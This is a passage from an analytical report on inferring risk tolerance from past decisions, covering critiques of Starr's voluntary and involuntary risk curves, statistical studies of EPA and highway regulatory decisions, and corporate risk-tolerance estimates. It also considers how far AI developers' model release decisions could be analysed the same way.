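Measuring risk per hour strongly affects the second conclusion. Suppose a climber faces one death per 100,000 hours and climbs for 50 hours a year, while a neighbour of a power plant faces one death per 100 million hours all year round. The climber's hourly risk is 1,000 times the neighbour's. But over a year, the climber's chance of dying is 0.05% and the neighbour's is about 0.009%, a ratio of only about six. Both comparisons are correct, but people who choose a dangerous hobby usually spend little time on it, so hourly rates make their tolerance look greater than yearly rates do.

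### Repeating the calculations

Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's analysis with his data. They began with miners, whose accident rates had seemed to rise with the cube of their hourly wage. A miner would earn something even in a safe mine, so only part of the wage can be compensation for danger. They estimated that the basic work paid about $2 an hour in 1967 and subtracted that amount. Accident rates then rose roughly linearly with the remaining pay.

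The same wages can give both results. Between $2.50 and $4 an hour, the wage rises by a factor of 1.6, but the part above $2 rises from 50 cents to $2, a factor of four. If risk is proportional to that part, it also rises by a factor of four. Since 1.6 cubed is about 4.1, an analyst who plots risk against the whole wage will find that risk rises very nearly as the cube of the wage.

Whether risk rises in proportion to pay or with the cube of pay affects what miners' wages imply about risk tolerance. If the relationship is linear, miners get the same extra pay for each added unit of risk, and dividing the extra pay by the added risk gives a single value of a statistical life. If risk rises with the cube of pay, the extra pay for each added unit of risk falls as mines get more dangerous. This could happen if the people who mind danger least choose the most dangerous mines, but then no single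 value would describe miners in general.

Even the straight-line relationship may not reflect pay for danger. Otway and Cohen cite guides to wage-setting in which job hazards account for at most 10% of total pay. For a job paying $3 an hour, that is at most 30 cents, but subtracting the base wage leaves $1, so most of that dollar would be for something else. They also found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller mines had higher accident rates. Connolly and Mazur had already added data from other kinds of mining and from several US states, and concluded that the wage data did not support a third-power relationship, or any relationship.

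For voluntary activities, the line that best fits Starr's points shows risk rising with the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplies the risk by about 3.5 instead of eight. The involuntary activities are a much weaker basis for a curve because Starr had only four: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Otway and Cohen fitted a line to the other three and found risk rising with roughly the sixth power of benefit, which would mean that doubling the benefit multiplies the acceptable risk by 64.

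The factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks depended on the two lines being parallel, but the refitted lines cross. With powers of 1.8 and 6, the ratio between them changes by a factor of about 18 every time the benefit doubles, so there is no single ratio. Beyond the crossing point, people would appear to tolerate more involuntary risk than voluntary risk.

The position of each point is also uncertain. Starr estimated what the country would lose without electricity, and so valued it at about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of US national income per head. Otway and Cohen instead used the output of the industry that supplies electricity, gas and sanitary services. Even if all of that output came from electricity, the benefit would be only about $100 per person. They did not claim that either method was right.

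Under a cube law, a tenfold difference in the benefit becomes a thousandfold difference in the acceptable risk, which is as large as Starr's gap between voluntary and involuntary activities. If electricity lay exactly on his involuntary line when valued at $1,000, then valuing it at $100, with the same number of deaths, would put it exactly on the voluntary line.

Otway and Cohen fitted the curves only to test Starr's cube relationship, and did not present the sixth power as a discovery. They said that so few points did not really justify fitting curves at all. They concluded that Starr's results were too sensitive to the assumptions and the handling of the data, and that simple mathematical laws of this kind probably don't exist. They were less critical of Starr, who had attached caveats to his results and commented on a draft of their paper, than of the people who cited those results as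 if they were laws of behaviour.

Their criticism does not undermine the general idea that people accept more risk for more benefit, since risk still rises with benefit in each refitted relationship. But an observer who wants a numerical estimate of acceptable risk needs the exponent. If a new technology offers ten times the benefit of an old one, the acceptable risk is about 63 times higher with an exponent of 1.8, 1,000 times higher with an exponent of 3, and a million times higher with an exponent of 6.

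Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published their own version of Starr's analysis in 1979, using 25 activities. A larger set makes a fitted line less dependent on any one point, but analysts still have to choose a dollar benefit and a measure of risk for each activity, and decide whether people take part in it voluntarily. These choices had caused much of the trouble with Starr's smaller set.

Using the disease rate as a yardstick has a different weakness. Road travel became safer per hour as more Americans took it up, but while participation in driving grew about sevenfold, real disposable income per person also grew about fourfold. Otway and Cohen suggested, without claiming to have proved it, that more people may have driven because they could afford cars. The levelling-off near the disease rate may therefore have nothing to do with how people judge risk.

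### Lederberg's criticism and Starr's reply

In January 1970 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg criticised Starr's method in a newspaper column, *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate In Terms of Electrocution*. He thought analysts were using shaky data and contrived models because they had nothing better. His main example was Starr's comparison of nuclear with conventional power, which counted four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station. Lederberg understood Starr to be arguing that this figure represented a balance society had already struck, so it could serve as a criterion for nuclear plants.

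Lederberg found the implications of this argument alarming. The analysis assumed that a catastrophe at a nuclear plant would cause ten fatal cancers per million people. A conventional station, at four deaths a year, causes ten deaths in two and a half years, so a nuclear plant serving a million people could have a catastrophe that often without causing more deaths. The owners would want a much safer plant, because they would need it to last at least 30 years to recover their investment. But Lederberg was not reassured by a limit on risk that was set by the owners' investment and might allow a catastrophe every 30 years.

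He also thought the inputs were unreliable and incomplete. Nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and the analysis left out injuries to unborn children and genetic mutations.

Lederberg's most important objection was that people have far less choice about nuclear risk. People who worry about electrocution can pay for safe wiring and well-maintained appliances, and what they spend is some evidence of what safety is worth to them, but they can't buy similar protection against a reactor accident. Lederberg wrote that he was not sure where he could emigrate. He wanted to use regulation, liability for damages, compulsory insurance or tax incentives to move the burden of risk from the public to the companies that sponsor and profit from untried technologies. In the break-even formula, liability and insurance raise the loss *L* that a company counts, which lowers the risk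 it will accept.

Starr replied within a week. He said he had described the historical balance between benefits and risks as an approximate, exploratory way to find out what values society's choices implied. He said he had not tried to establish or advocate criteria of social value, or to use the analysis to promote nuclear power, and that he had used the nuclear example to show that protecting a large investment can require more safety than public acceptance does. He agreed that deaths were only one of the social costs, and said a more complete study should include disabilities and other harms.

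He also rejected the comparison with household wiring, because homes use electricity the same way whether it comes from coal or uranium. This answers Lederberg well, but it creates a problem for Starr's criterion. If some of the four deaths a year are electrocutions at home, they would still happen with nuclear power, and the reactor should not get credit for them.

Starr's defence that he only described trade-offs is partly convincing. An analyst can report, without approving, that Americans put up with a certain number of road deaths. But Starr called the historical balances "acceptable" and assumed that the preferences behind them were stable enough to use for prediction. Otway and Cohen understood the aim of the work as finding criteria for national decisions about acceptable risk. Readers who took the curves as permission for a new technology went further than Starr said he intended,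 though his wording made that easy.

### Asking people about the same risks

If society had reached an acceptable balance, most people should find current risks acceptable. Fischhoff and four colleagues tested this in a survey published in 1978. They recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) describe the method in *What makes risk acceptable* and report a 2013 repeat with 75 Americans recruited online.

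Some participants rated the total benefit to society of 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. The others rated the risk of death. In both groups the lowest item scored 10, and an item that seemed twice as beneficial or risky scored 20. Everyone then said whether each activity's current risk was acceptable. Participants who thought it too high said how many times safer the activity would have to be, and those who thought it lower than necessary said how many times riskier it could be. Dividing the perceived risk by this adjustment gave an acceptable level. In 2013, for example, the participants who rated risk scored motor vehicles at 50 and wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable score was about 6.3.

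In 1978, half of the participants' judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40% were that its risk was acceptable, and 10% were that it could be riskier. The participants saw little systematic relationship between the current risks and benefits of the 30 activities. But once the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels that participants would accept, activities with larger benefits tended to have larger acceptable risks, with correlations of 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other. The participants seem to have agreed with Starr that a larger benefit can justify a larger risk, but not that society had already achieved this balance.

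Fox-Glassman and Weber did not find the same relationship between acceptable risk and benefit. The correlations in their survey were −0.12 and −0.19, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Respondents judged that an activity should be safer in only about 26% of cases, and that its risk was acceptable in 66%. People's ranking of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years.

This comparison does not cleanly test Starr's assumption that preferences endure. Fox-Glassman and Weber think people were probably more satisfied in 2013 because many activities had become safer. For instance, the share of Americans who smoked had fallen from 34% to 19%, and yearly firearm deaths had fallen from 16 to about 10 per 100,000 people. If so, the underlying preferences could have stayed the same. But the Oregon participants came from a liberal, environmentally minded group and may have had stricter standards.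 Both samples were small, and neither could show what Americans in general would accept.

Averages can also hide disagreement about what is acceptable. The 2013 participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet their average adjustment for handguns was between 1.0 and 1.1, which suggests that they were content with the current risk. But the average was a geometric mean, so it would also be exactly 1 if one person wanted handguns to be twice as safe and another would accept twice the risk. Agreement about the adjustments was weak, at 0.28 and 0.21 in the two groups on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An average tolerance may therefore not match any individual's view, as with the company directors who approved a release for opposite reasons.

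### From accepted to acceptable

A Cato Institute article on safety sets out economists' argument for why the risks people take might be acceptable to them. If people judge risks accurately, they will pursue a risky activity until its marginal benefit, the benefit of doing slightly more of it, equals its marginal cost in accidents. A skier, for example, keeps skiing until one more run is no longer worth the added chance of a broken leg. The skier is then in equilibrium, and neither more nor less skiing would be an improvement.

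This argument does not produce Starr's curves. Equilibrium concerns the last run of the season, but Starr plotted the total yearly benefit against the average risk per hour. Two skiers who face the same hourly risk on the same slope could both be in equilibrium even if one values the season at $1,000 and the other at $100. No curve that assigns a different acceptable risk to each benefit could pass through both of their points on his chart.

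The skier also chooses only how much to ski, not how safe the slope is. Drivers choose their cars and journeys, but other people make most of the decisions about the roads. Drivers may accept a dangerous road because it is the only way to work, and they might pay for a safer one if somebody offered it. Fischhoff's point that people accept options rather than risks applies here, because a death rate doesn't show which safer options were missing.

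Trial and error also takes time. Deaths per hour of driving fell over decades, so an analyst has to decide which year shows the acceptable level. Deaths in one year may prompt a correction in the next, in which case the record includes risks that society was about to reject. And the process works only if society can identify its errors and survive them, and a large enough catastrophe may leave no chance to make a correction.

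People must also know what risk they are taking. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) observed in *Facts vs. Fears* that people respond to the hazards they perceive, and that these perceptions can be faulty. Otway and Cohen noted that accident records, which count actual deaths, can't show how people perceived the risks and benefits at the time. Suppose some miners demand an extra $1,000 a year because they think their yearly risk of death is 1 in 10,000, when it is really 1 in 1,000. Based on the risk they perceive, they want $10 million per expected death. An analyst who divides the same pay by the true risk gets $1 million, and so underestimates how much they value their lives by a factor of ten.

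Starr warned that the public's acceptance of involuntary risks might reflect the influence of "authorities or dogma" rather than independent judgement. This concession matters because involuntary risks are the ones on which a government is most likely to want guidance. If people put up with a hazard because officials told them it was safe, the officials cannot then cite that acceptance as evidence that the hazard is acceptable.

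A society's average risk also doesn't show who bears it. Starr compared the risk from the Vietnam War with the risk of disease and found that they were not substantially different for society as a whole. But that comparison averages the soldiers' deaths over the whole population, most of whom did not fight. Deaths from coal-fired electricity may likewise include miners, who are paid for the danger, and people near the power station, who may get only the electricity that everyone else gets. A low average risk could be acceptable to most of the public but not to the people most exposed to it.

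Starr separated voluntary from involuntary risks, a distinction that is morally important but hard to apply. He classed motor vehicles and commercial aviation as involuntary. When Fox-Glassman and Weber asked people to rate activities from 1 for voluntary to 7 for involuntary, motor vehicles scored 3.04 and commercial aviation 2.88, both on the voluntary side of the midpoint. Electric power scored 4.24. An analyst who followed these ratings would keep only electric power from Starr's three usable involuntary points, which is not enough to fit a curve.

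Voluntariness is also only one of many characteristics that might explain why people tolerate some risks more than others. The surveys asked about nine, including whether people can control a risk, whether it is new, whether it kills many people at once and whether it inspires dread. These characteristics tend to go together. In the 2013 ratings, for example, risks that seemed more involuntary also tended to seem less controllable (a correlation of −0.80). A difference in tolerated risk between voluntary and involuntary activities might therefore be due to how controllable or how new the activities are.

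With nine characteristics and only a few activities, an analyst who looks at the data first has a good chance of finding some way to divide the points into two neat lines. A fairer test would be to choose the characteristic in advance and see whether it predicts the risks of activities outside the original set. The same problem would arise with AI developers. If one company accepts a risk that another refuses, an observer can nearly always find a difference between their models that seems to explain it, such as how new the capability is or whether the users have consented.

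### From a society's outcomes to an institution's choices

The number of Americans killed on the roads resulted from millions of separate choices by drivers, carmakers, road builders and legislators, most of whom knew only part of the result. Calling that number society's risk tolerance treats it as if one person had chosen it. An AI developer is closer to a single decision-maker, even if its directors disagree, because it eventually either releases a model or doesn't.

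Starr's task was easier in another respect, because when a common activity kills thousands of people a year, the death rate is a good estimate of the risk that participants faced. Past outcomes are almost useless for estimating the risk of rare catastrophes. A developer that releases 20 models has a 99.8% chance of avoiding a catastrophe if each release carries a 0.01% risk, and an 82% chance if each carries a 1% risk. Even at 14% per release, the chance is about 5%. An observer who sees only 20 safe releases could not rule out any of these risks with much confidence, although they differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

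A company that knowingly accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe has the same tolerance whether or not the catastrophe happens, so evidence of its tolerance has to come from choices it made before the outcome was known. Regulations and court rulings are closer to this kind of evidence than accident statistics are, because an identifiable body makes each decision and often has to give its reasons.

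## Statistical studies of regulators' decisions

When a regulator has ruled on hundreds of similar cases, analysts can treat the rulings as data. They code each case as approved or refused, add the risks and costs that officials knew about and the groups that lobbied them, and look for the trade-off that best predicts the rulings. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975), the economist Daniel McFadden developed such a method, which infers a rule that an organisation behaves "as if" it were following. In a second paper of the same name (1976), he applied the method to the freeway routes chosen by the California Division of Highways. He tested which form of cost-benefit calculation fitted the choices, what value the agency implicitly put on indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced it.

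The words "as if" limit the claim to the pattern in the decisions. Highway officials may never have put a price on a quiet neighbourhood. But if they regularly routed freeways around such places when the detour cost less than a certain amount, and through them when it cost more, that amount would help predict their next choice.

### The price of an avoided cancer

In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it intended to ban asbestos in 39 products. For 31 of them, it estimated how many cancer cases a ban would avoid and how much the ban would cost producers and consumers. It later banned 21 of the 31. *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (Van Houtven and Cropper, 1996) compared the EPA's estimates with these decisions.

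The EPA mostly banned asbestos products where a ban would cost little per cancer case avoided. It banned one type of drum brake lining at about $100,000 per case, but did not ban asbestos diaphragms, which would have cost more than $10 billion per case. No single cut-off fits its decisions on asbestos shingles and packing, because it banned shingles at $77 million per case but did not ban packing at $43 million.

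A binary choice model allows for such exceptions by predicting the probability of a ban:

$$P(\text{ban}) = \Phi(k + aM - cC).$$

*M* is the number of cancer cases a ban would avoid and *C* is its cost in millions of dollars. The function Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns the score in brackets into the probability of a ban. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance, a score of 1 about 84%, and a score of −1 about 16%. The analyst picks the values of *k*, *a* and *c* that make the agency's actual decisions most probable.

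Van Houtven and Cropper estimated *a* at 4.85 and *c* at 0.099. Avoiding one more cancer case therefore raises the score as much as $49 million of extra cost lowers it, so the agency's implied threshold is $49 million per case avoided. On this estimate, the EPA would accept about two expected cancer cases to keep a product on the market if banning it would cost $98 million. The shingles get a score of about −0.8, or a 20% chance of a ban, so under the model, their ban is an exception due to something outside the data, such as politics.

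The EPA published its risk estimates, so this method can separate beliefs from values, which cannot be done from release decisions alone. Van Houtven and Cropper used the official estimates even where they doubted them, because those were the ones officials were using.

The threshold is less precise than its 95% confidence interval of $37 million to $61 million implies. The model predicts 27 of the 31 decisions correctly, compared with 21 for always guessing "ban". But a rule of banning everything that costs less than $100 million per case would also get 27 right, because only two products lie between $49 million and $100 million, and the EPA banned one and allowed the other. The narrow interval therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption about how exceptions are distributed.

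Decisions with little at stake provide almost no evidence of an agency's risk tolerance. Banning asbestos in automatic transmission parts cost only $200,000, but it avoided so few cancers that the cost per case was $500 million. A ban on asbestos in acetylene cylinders would have cost even less in total, but $2.7 billion per case. Under the model, the two bans had almost the same probability, about 62% for transmission parts, yet the EPA banned the first use and not the second. The $500 million figure is therefore a poor guide to what the EPA would pay per case when the total cost was large.

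Van Houtven and Cropper give three reasons why the true threshold could be higher than $49 million. The EPA discounted future costs but not future cancers. If all the cases would have occurred ten years later, discounting them at 3% a year raises the threshold to $65 million. The agency also assumed that substitutes for asbestos were harmless, and its methods probably overestimated the risk. Correcting for these problems gives a more accurate cost per cancer avoided, but the corrections matter less for inferring the agency's risk tolerance if its officials believed the original figures.

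In 1991 a federal appeals court overturned the asbestos ban. The court said that the EPA had ignored the timing of the cancers and the dangers of substitutes, and that the costs were too high for the benefits. Studies of workers' pay put the value of a statistical life at around $5 million, a tenth of the EPA's implied threshold of $49 million. The EPA was prepared to impose costs up to that threshold, but the court did not accept it as the right balance.

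### Farm workers and consumers

Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, studied a larger set of EPA decisions, covering 19 pesticide ingredients that cause cancer in laboratory animals and that the EPA reviewed between 1975 and 1989. The EPA could cancel an ingredient for one crop and keep it for another, so each pairing of ingredient and crop counts as a decision. The agency cancelled 96 of the 245 pairings.

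For each pairing of a pesticide with a crop, the researchers recorded the EPA's estimates of the cancer risk to workers who apply the pesticide, workers who mix it and people who eat the crop. They also recorded evidence of harm to reproduction or marine life, farmers' losses in the first year after a ban, and whether environmental groups, growers or academics had commented. The decisions implied that the EPA would impose about $35 million in losses to avoid one cancer case among workers who apply pesticides, but only $60,000 to avoid one among consumers.

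Officials may have cared more about the workers, who were few, identifiable and at much greater individual risk. They may also have distrusted the dietary estimates, which usually assumed that farmers treated the whole crop and that residues stayed at the legal maximum. Van Houtven and Cropper report that the EPA used such methods to attribute 200 cancer cases a year to macadamia nuts sprayed with a single fungicide. If officials privately divided the dietary estimates by 100, they valued each case they actually expected at $6 million rather than $60,000. An analyst can substitute published estimates for officials' beliefs only if the officials took those estimates seriously.

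The figure for workers has a different weakness, which is that the EPA seldom reported how many people applied a given pesticide to a given crop. Van Houtven and Cropper's reanalysis of the decisions assumed 10,000 for every pesticide and crop, and arrived at $52 million per cancer avoided, with a standard error of $30 million. Yet Cropper and colleagues put the real numbers between a few dozen and a few thousand. If the average were 1,000, each ban would avoid a tenth as many cancers, and the same decisions would imply about $520 million per cancer avoided.

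Cancellation was much more likely when environmental groups had commented, and less likely when growers or academics had. The implied value for workers stayed between $32 million and $39 million whether or not the model included these comments. But the effect of lobbying is hard to separate from the effect of the facts of a case, because environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life, and growers commented more often when they had more to lose. A lack of comments can also be misleading. Environmental groups filed none while Anne Burford, whom environmentalists widely regarded as unsympathetic, ran the EPA. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the groups may have thought commenting was futile.

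The 245 decisions also contain less information than 245 independent ones would. For 14 of the 19 ingredients, the EPA made the same choice for every crop, and one ingredient, captan, accounts for 44 of the 96 cancellations. Cropper, Evans and Berardi report that the agency reversed 39% of its initial decisions to cancel and 16% of its initial decisions to continue, so an analyst who coded the initial decisions instead of the final ones would be studying a noticeably different set of choices.

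### Fixed limits and trade-offs

A regulator might always act when a risk exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the cost. In *Cancer risk management*, Travis, Richter and colleagues (1987) looked for such limits in 132 decisions by US federal agencies about substances that cause cancer. Their main measures were the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk and the expected annual cancer deaths in the whole exposed population.

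Agencies regulated every chemical that exposed members of the public to an individual risk above 4 in 1,000. When a chemical threatened the entire US population, they always acted above about 3 in 10,000. They took no action below about 1 in 10,000 when few people were exposed, or below 1 in a million when everyone was. Between these limits, the decision seemed to depend on cost. Agencies regulated a chemical if doing so cost less than about $2 million per life saved, and otherwise did not. That figure comes from only 23 chemicals and is a small fraction of the $49 million that the asbestos decisions imply, so the result evidently depends heavily on which decisions are studied.

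The "always" and "never" levels are also sensitive to single decisions, because each depends on the most extreme cases in the sample. One decision to tolerate a risk of 1 in 100 would have raised the level above which agencies always acted.

Cropper and colleagues tested for fixed limits in the pesticide decisions. They found no level of risk below which the EPA allowed every use, since it banned captan on some crops where the risk was minute but a ban would cost farmers almost nothing. The EPA did ban every use above certain levels, such as a lifetime risk of 1.7 in 10,000 for consumers, but adding these limits to the model did not improve the fit by a statistically significant amount. In the version that Van Houtven and Cropper published in 1996, the test statistic was 7.80, just short of the 7.82 it needed to exceed, so the data can hardly rule out a fixed upper limit.

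The EPA's rules on hazardous air pollutants give better evidence, because a court changed the agency's instructions partway through. The 1970 Clean Air Act told the EPA to set these limits with "an ample margin of safety" and without regard to cost. Van Houtven and Cropper examined its decisions on 40 sources of benzene, arsenic, vinyl chloride and radioactive materials. The agency usually had several options for each source, so their model predicts which option gets the highest score. It implies that the EPA weighed costs anyway, at about $15 million per cancer case avoided. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could consider costs only after reducing the risk to an acceptable level. After that, the EPA seems to have kept weighing costs at the same rate where the most exposed person's lifetime risk was below 1 in 10,000, and to have ignored costs where it was higher.

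The EPA's decisions on elemental phosphorus plants, which emitted radioactive material, illustrate the change. In 1984 the EPA chose not to regulate the plants, although their most exposed neighbours faced a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000. Its most cost-effective option would have cost $83 million per cancer case avoided. In 1989 it estimated the risk at about 6 in 10,000 and chose an option that reduced it to 1 in 10,000. That option cost $50 million per case avoided, more than three times the earlier trade-off. Reducing the risk further would have cost about $900 million per additional case avoided, and the EPA declined to do so.

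A reader of the statute alone would have concluded that the EPA ignored costs all along. Fitting a single model to all 40 decisions would give $153 million per case, which doesn't describe the agency either before or after the ruling.

### Hazardous waste and missing benefits

The trade-off that predicts a regulator's decisions may have little to do with the risk itself. Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied 130 sites in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. They found that the risk levels that regulators aimed for depended largely on political variables and on biases in how people perceive risk. These biases included anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting number, and the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge a danger more likely if examples come easily to mind. Regulators also treated risks to possible future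 residents of a site much like risks to current residents.

Viscusi and Hamilton used quantile regression to examine cheap and expensive cleanups separately, instead of only the average. Politics affected the cost per cancer avoided most strongly among the least efficient cleanups, a difference that an average for the whole programme would hide.

According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, cleanup cost more than $100 million per cancer case averted at 101 of the 145 sites where it would avert any. This does not show that the EPA valued a cancer case at $100 million, because some of the spending reflects Congress's 1986 requirement that cleanups be permanent. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper found that the EPA itself also seemed to want permanence, and would spend up to $40 million more at larger sites to burn contaminated soil rather than seal it in place.

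*The Superfund Debate*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized Hamilton and Viscusi for using cancer as their main measure of benefit and comparing it with the whole cost of each cleanup. At old mines, which are among the most expensive sites, the main health concern is often nerve damage from lead. Suppose a $20 million cleanup prevents 0.1 cancer cases, so that it appears to cost $200 million per case. If officials would have paid $15 million to deal with the lead alone, they spent only $5 million on preventing cancer, or $50 million per case. Counting only one of the harms a regulator cares about makes the regulator look less tolerant of that harm than it is.

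### Deaths for hours on the highway

When many governments make the same choice, their decisions can also reveal a limit. In 1987 the US federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004) estimated that the higher limit increased speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35%.

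Ashenfelter and Greenstone calculated that, in the 21 states with complete data that raised their speed limits, drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, with a sampling error of perhaps a third. If these states valued the time saved more than the lives lost, they valued a life at no more than $1.54 million. Similarly, a company's decision to release an AI system puts an upper limit on the weight it gives to a catastrophe.

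The states' true valuation could be much lower, because a state that would have accepted one death to save 10,000 hours, worth about $120,000, would also have raised its speed limit. States that kept the old limit provide evidence of a lower bound, because they apparently thought the time saved was not worth the deaths. Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to use the differences between states to estimate the value itself. Their estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

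The upper limit depends on what an hour is worth to drivers. If they valued it at half the average wage, the limit would fall to $770,000. The limit also depends on what state legislators expected, because Ashenfelter and Greenstone measured the deaths after the decision, whereas the EPA had its risk estimates before it acted. If legislators had expected fatality rates to rise by 10% instead of 35%, they would have expected to save drivers about 440,000 hours per death, and their decision would show only that they valued a life at less than about $5.4 million.

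### Measures that nobody adopted

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing premature death in the United States. The median cost per year of life saved was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. These medians may not reflect what society actually pays, so they don't by themselves show that regulators value a year of life about 150 times more when the threat is a toxin than when it is something a doctor could treat.

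Heinzerling (2002) explained the problem with this reading in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*. Nine of the ten most expensive measures were toxin controls that no agency ever put into effect. The most expensive, at $99 billion per year of life saved, would have controlled chloroform from paper mills, and no agency had even proposed it.

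In a later study, Tengs and the policy analyst John Graham used 185 measures to argue that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving money to the most cost-effective ones. Heinzerling found that the EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in that study. Tengs replied that experts she had interviewed said some measures might be partly in use even though the EPA had never required them. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. If they hadn't, nobody was spending money on those controls that could be moved to other measures.

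When officials reject a measure, as the EPA did with ten asbestos products, the rejection is evidence that they found the cost too high, and a binary choice model uses it that way. The cost of a measure that nobody proposed is not evidence of any regulator's preferences.

Even if the list included only adopted measures, its median would be a poor estimate of a regulator's limit. The median cost of the EPA's 21 asbestos bans was about $4 million per cancer case avoided, less than a tenth of the implied threshold, because many of the bans cost so little per case that an agency with a much lower limit would also have adopted them.

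Heinzerling also found that the list included some measures more than once. Controls on arsenic from glass factories appear at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life, because two analysts had disagreed. Tengs and colleagues discounted future years of life at 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counts as about an eighth of a year now. This makes toxin control look expensive, since cancers often take decades to develop.

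Tengs told the Senate that she and Graham had not analysed the output of the regulatory system and did not imply that they had. This is a fair defence of the original list, which includes many things besides regulations, but a weaker one of Graham, who had cited the research when he told Congress that the way the country allocated life-saving money was "statistical murder".

### Whether AI releases provide similar data

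These studies were possible because regulators had kept unusually good records. AI developers' decisions to release models meet few of the same conditions:

| What an analyst needs | EPA decisions on asbestos and pesticides | Releases of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar decisions | 31 products; 245 pesticide uses | A few a year per developer, about differing models |
| Recorded refusals | Ten products spared; 149 pesticide uses kept | Few, and often without a stated reason |
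| Risk estimates made beforehand | Published, in numbers, for many cases | Mostly verbal ratings |
| Costs and benefits of each option | Published, in dollars, for most cases | Rarely published |
| A stable decision rule | Broadly the same law throughout | Developers revise their policies between models |
| Freedom to choose | Limited by law and open to challenge in court | Wide |

The EPA was deciding whether to ban a product, so not banning it counts as the refusal, whereas for an AI developer the refusal is withholding a model.

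The only advantage of studying AI developers this way, rather than regulators, is that developers have more freedom to choose. A release is less likely to reflect a legislature's preferences, as the permanent Superfund cleanups partly did. But developers face pressure from competitors and investors, and an analyst would need to include that pressure in the model, as Cropper and colleagues included comments from growers.

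The shortage of refusals is probably the most serious gap, because releases alone put no upper bound on an institution's risk tolerance. A binary choice model fitted only to releases would return an infinite limit. With one or two refusals, the estimate would still depend almost entirely on those cases, much as the levels found by Travis and colleagues depended on the extremes of their sample.

Verbal ratings like Meta's and Anthropic's would allow a rougher analysis of where on the scale a developer stops. It would be reliable only if the developer used the words consistently and did not choose ratings to fit decisions it had already made.

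Combining the decisions of several companies would enlarge the sample, but an analyst who fitted a single model to all of them would be assuming that they share one tolerance. The air pollution rules show that this assumption can be badly wrong even within one agency. The analyst could estimate a separate tolerance for each company, but each estimate would again depend on a handful of releases.

A company's smaller decisions might be more useful because there are more of them. Cropper and colleagues had 245 decisions instead of 19 because the EPA ruled on each crop separately. More recently, *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides* examined what explained the EPA's decisions on 2,722 pesticide uses. An AI developer likewise decides which customers may use a risky capability and which kinds of request its filters should block, and it presumably refuses some. If it recorded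 the estimated risk and cost of each choice, an analyst could use similar methods to estimate how it trades one off against the other. But these decisions would mostly concern ordinary misuse, and the company might weigh a catastrophe quite differently.

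## Estimates of risk tolerance from companies' investments

Companies make investment decisions far more often than they decide whether to release something dangerous, and they usually estimate the costs and payoffs beforehand. Since the 1960s, decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices under uncertainty, have used these investment decisions to measure "corporate risk tolerance". This is a sum of money that indicates how large a gamble a company will take with its own funds, not a probability of harm to anyone.

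### Pricing a gamble

Analysts usually assume that the company has an exponential utility function,

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/R},$$

where *x* is a gain or loss and *R* is the corporate risk tolerance. The curve gets flatter as gains grow and steeper as losses grow, so losing $10 million hurts the company more than winning $10 million helps it. With a very large *R* the curve is almost straight, and the company goes by averages.

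The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that the company would just accept in its place. If the outcomes *xᵢ* have probabilities *pᵢ*, it is

$$C = -R \ln\left(\sum_i p_i e^{-x_i/R}\right).$$

As a rule of thumb, *R* is the sum at which an even chance of winning *R* or losing half of *R* is just acceptable. In an example from Walls (2006), in *Financial risk-taking and performance*, a company rejects an even chance of winning $30 million or losing $15 million, but is indifferent when the prize is $25 million and the loss half that. Its *R* is about $25 million. (The exact sum is 0.96*R*, so the rule is off by about 4%.)

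Suppose an oil company can drill a well with a 30% chance of making $100 million and a 70% chance of losing $20 million. The well is worth $16 million on average, but about $9 million to a company with an *R* of $200 million. A company with an *R* of $50 million would pay about $4 million to avoid drilling it. The certainty equivalent is zero when *R* is about $71.5 million, so drilling implies an *R* above that figure and declining implies an *R* below it. Decisions to release or withhold a model put bounds on a break-even probability in the same way.

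*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a proof that the exponential curve follows from one extra assumption. The assumption is that adding the same sum to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that sum. Writing this as an equation, differentiating it twice and dividing one result by the other shows that *u*″/*u*′ must be constant, which is true only of straight lines and exponentials.

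The assumption is convenient because it lets an analyst add up the certainty equivalents of independent gambles, and so judge each well separately. But it also means that a company's existing wealth does not affect its willingness to take risks. A company that had just lost nine-tenths of its cash would be as willing to drill as before, which is hard to believe. An estimate of *R* is therefore best applied only to the period and size of gamble it came from.

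### Asking executives

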